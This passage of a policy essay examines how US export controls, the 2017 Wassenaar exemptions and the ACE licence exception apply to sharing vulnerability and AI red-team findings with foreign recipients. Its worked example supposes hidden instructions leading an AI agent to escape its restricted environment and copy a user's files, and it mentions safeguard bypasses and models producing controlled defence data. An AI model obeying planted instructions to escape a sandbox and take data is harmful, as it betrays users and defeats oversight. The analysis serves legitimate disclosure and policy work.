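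Under the draft, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed one licence to explain the attack to the company and another to ask a colleague in Tokyo to check the work. BIS estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to complete, but the flaw would have stayed unfixed while officials considered the application.

BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters feared the rule would discourage well-intentioned research and so weaken American security, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports the security industry's objection that the control on technology would have covered proofs of concept. BIS has since maintained that exploits themselves are not controlled. That answers only part of the objection, because a proof of concept usually comes with an explanation,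 which could have needed a licence.

The draft would also have treated careful researchers worse than careless ones. Because export rules don't apply to published information, a researcher might have needed a licence to report a flaw privately to the one company able to fix it, but would not have needed one to post the flaw online for everyone.

### The exemptions of 2017

The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the control on attack systems and excluded ordinary software updates. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who took part in the talks, called the progress "substantial and important" in an article for The Hill.

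BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) give both definitions, which in paraphrase are:

- Vulnerability disclosure is the process of identifying, reporting or analysing a vulnerability with the people or organisations responsible for fixing it, or for coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it.
- Cyber incident response is the process of exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with people or organisations that have the same responsibilities, so that they can deal with it.

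Eligible recipients include product developers, companies' security staff, computer emergency teams and organisers of bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

These exemptions depend on who receives the document and why, so nobody has to separate fix-relevant from capability-relevant detail within it. An explanation of a flaw is exempt when a researcher sends it to the company that will fix the flaw, but the same explanation may be controlled when the researcher sends it to someone who is merely curious. The sender therefore has to know what the recipient does and trust the recipient's purpose.

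BIS does not exempt general research, in which researchers share knowledge without a particular flaw to fix. It refused commenters' request for such an exemption in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2022), but said that much of what worried the commenters, such as describing attackers' techniques or naming vulnerable products, had never been controlled.

### The licence exception

BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the revised control into US law and took effect in March 2022. BIS received only 12 comments on the rule, which suggests that the exemptions had met most of the earlier objections.

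The rule also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). It lets people export items that are still controlled without applying for a licence, unless the recipient is on a list of exclusions. The current text is in eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, part of a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations:

| Recipient | Can the sender use the exception? |
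|---|---|
| Anyone in the most restricted countries, such as Iran and Cuba | No |
| Government bodies of a longer list of countries, including China and Russia | No, apart from narrow allowances for police and national incident-response teams in places such as Israel and Taiwan |
| Private companies and individuals in China, Russia and some other countries on that list | Only for disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a US company's subsidiary, a bank, an insurer or a civil health institution |
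| Nearly everyone else | Yes |

The exception is never available if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

"Government" here includes state research institutes, telephone companies in which a government controls at least 25% of the votes, and individuals acting on a government's behalf. One company told BIS that it would have to check the affiliation of researchers abroad before communicating with them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement.

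Mistakes about a recipient can be expensive. The chip-design company Cadence paid $140 million in 2025 after selling to a Chinese military university that was using another name, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The case concerned chip-design tools, but a lawyer advising on a red-team finding would take it into account.

The exception seems to have a gap for Chinese companies. It excludes recipients that act for a government, but not private recipients that the law could force to pass the information on. An American researcher may report a flaw to a private Chinese software maker without a licence, and the company then has two days to tell a ministry under China's 2021 rule. Microsoft does ask applicants to its early-warning programme about such duties. Closing the gap would have a drawback, because the Chinese company's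 customers need the fix too.

### One finding, three destinations

Suppose a US developer's red team discovers that hidden instructions can make an AI agent break out of its restricted environment and copy a user's files. The finding includes a proof of concept and an explanation of how to build similar attacks. Assume the explanation is detailed enough to count as technology for developing intrusion software, and the developer has no reason to suspect misuse. The developer wants to share the finding with a colleague abroad, a foreign national in its office, and the public.

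Emailing a finding to a colleague abroad is an export, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any transmission out of the United States. Showing it to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export", because US law treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that this doesn't apply to permanent US residents or to certain protected people, such as refugees.

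| Recipient | Shared to fix the flaw | Shared for general research |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague at a German company | No licence | No licence, under the exception |
| Colleague at the developer's own Chinese subsidiary | No licence | No licence, under the exception |
| Researcher at an unrelated private Chinese company | No licence if the company is responsible for a fix | Licence needed |
| Researcher at a Chinese state laboratory | Unclear | Licence needed |
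| Chinese citizen on a work visa in the developer's US office | No licence | No licence, unless the person acts for the Chinese government |
| Everyone, through a public website | No licence | No licence |

A Chinese engineer in the California office can therefore read the finding out of general interest. If the engineer moves to Beijing and joins an unrelated company, the developer needs a licence to send them the same document. The exception doesn't cover an Iranian colleague in California.

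It is unclear whether the state laboratory could receive the information without a licence, because BIS has published two statements that are hard to reconcile. In 2021 it wrote that the exemption for technology applies to every type of recipient. In later FAQs it wrote that exports to governments on the list need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure. The statements can both be right if the second refers only to attack systems, which depend on the licence exception. The laboratory could then receive the written explanation without a licence, but not a tool for delivering the attack. This is an interpretation, so a cautious developer would ask BIS first.

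The table also applies only if no recipient is on the Entity List, because exports to listed organisations may need a licence even when the disclosure exemption applies. BIS wrote a rule that would extend the list's extra restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but suspended it until 10 November 2026.

### Why publication is simpler

The rule in the last row of the table is settled law. Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website or distributing it without limits at a public conference is enough, according to SLAC's *Publicly Available*. The exclusion reflects the constitutional protection of free access to information, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The exclusion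 is also practical, since a licence can't keep foreign readers from a public web page.

However, the precautions that make sharing safer often restrict dissemination. A developer that sends its finding to 50 vetted researchers under an embargo, or under tailored usage agreements like those in the Paraphrase Project, has not published it. The developer must therefore consider where each researcher is, whom they work for and what they will do with the finding. If it posts the whole finding online, it doesn't have to check anyone, even though the readers could include an Iranian intelligence officer.

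This gives developers a bad but fairly weak incentive. The exemptions and the exception cover most of the people a developer would want to warn, so publishing avoids the need for a licence in only a few cases. In those cases, a licence may also come too late. BIS processed applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, and AI models can turn a patch into a working attack within hours.

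One remedy would be for BIS to exempt findings shared through managed access, where an approved custodian releases them only to vetted applicants. A developer would then not face more legal work for choosing the safer method. The custodian would still have to exclude the recipients that worry BIS most.

### Findings about AI models

The US control list has no entry specifically for findings about AI models. A January 2025 rule added certain model weights (the trained parameters), but BIS announced four months later that it was rescinding the rule, and the agency has not enforced it. The rule's text was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. Even if BIS enforced the rule, it would not cover a report that contains no weights.

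The intrusion-software control could still apply to some AI findings, but its scope is open to interpretation. The agent in the worked example defeats a protection and takes data, so instructions for building such attacks are plausibly covered. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write something offensive probably isn't, because it steals no data and runs no outside program. It is also debatable whether a plain-English prompt is software.

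The intrusion-software control mostly doesn't cover research knowledge, because an account of how a developer trained a model, or of what is speeding up its research, doesn't explain how to break into a computer. For example, the control would do little to stop a foreign rival from getting the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, so Anthropic's redactions were the main protection.

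A red-team finding can also include controlled information from an unrelated field. If testers persuade a model to describe a missile guidance system, the transcript might contain technical data that the United States restricts. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that such information is controlled whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with straightforward questions, and each produced information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving others a guide.

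On this view, a developer could break the law by showing an unedited transcript to a foreign employee. Publishing the transcript might not help, because fewer forms of publication count as making information public under the separate rules for defence data. The safest course is to remove the model's answer and describe its subject in general terms, which usually leaves enough for another developer to test its own model. Just Security recommends that AI companies log the use of internal models and screen staff, as universities and defence companies already do. It also notes that the responsible agencies have not issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs, so these legal questions remain unsettled.

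In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* traces the order to a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, but the order covered only the models, not the researchers' finding.

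Commerce gave the order in a private letter, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Commerce might be able to restrict a company's unpublished findings in the same way, though lawyers already dispute whether it had the authority for the June order. The administration's framework for testing AI models is also unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could legally receive a red-team finding but be unable to test it on the model concerned.
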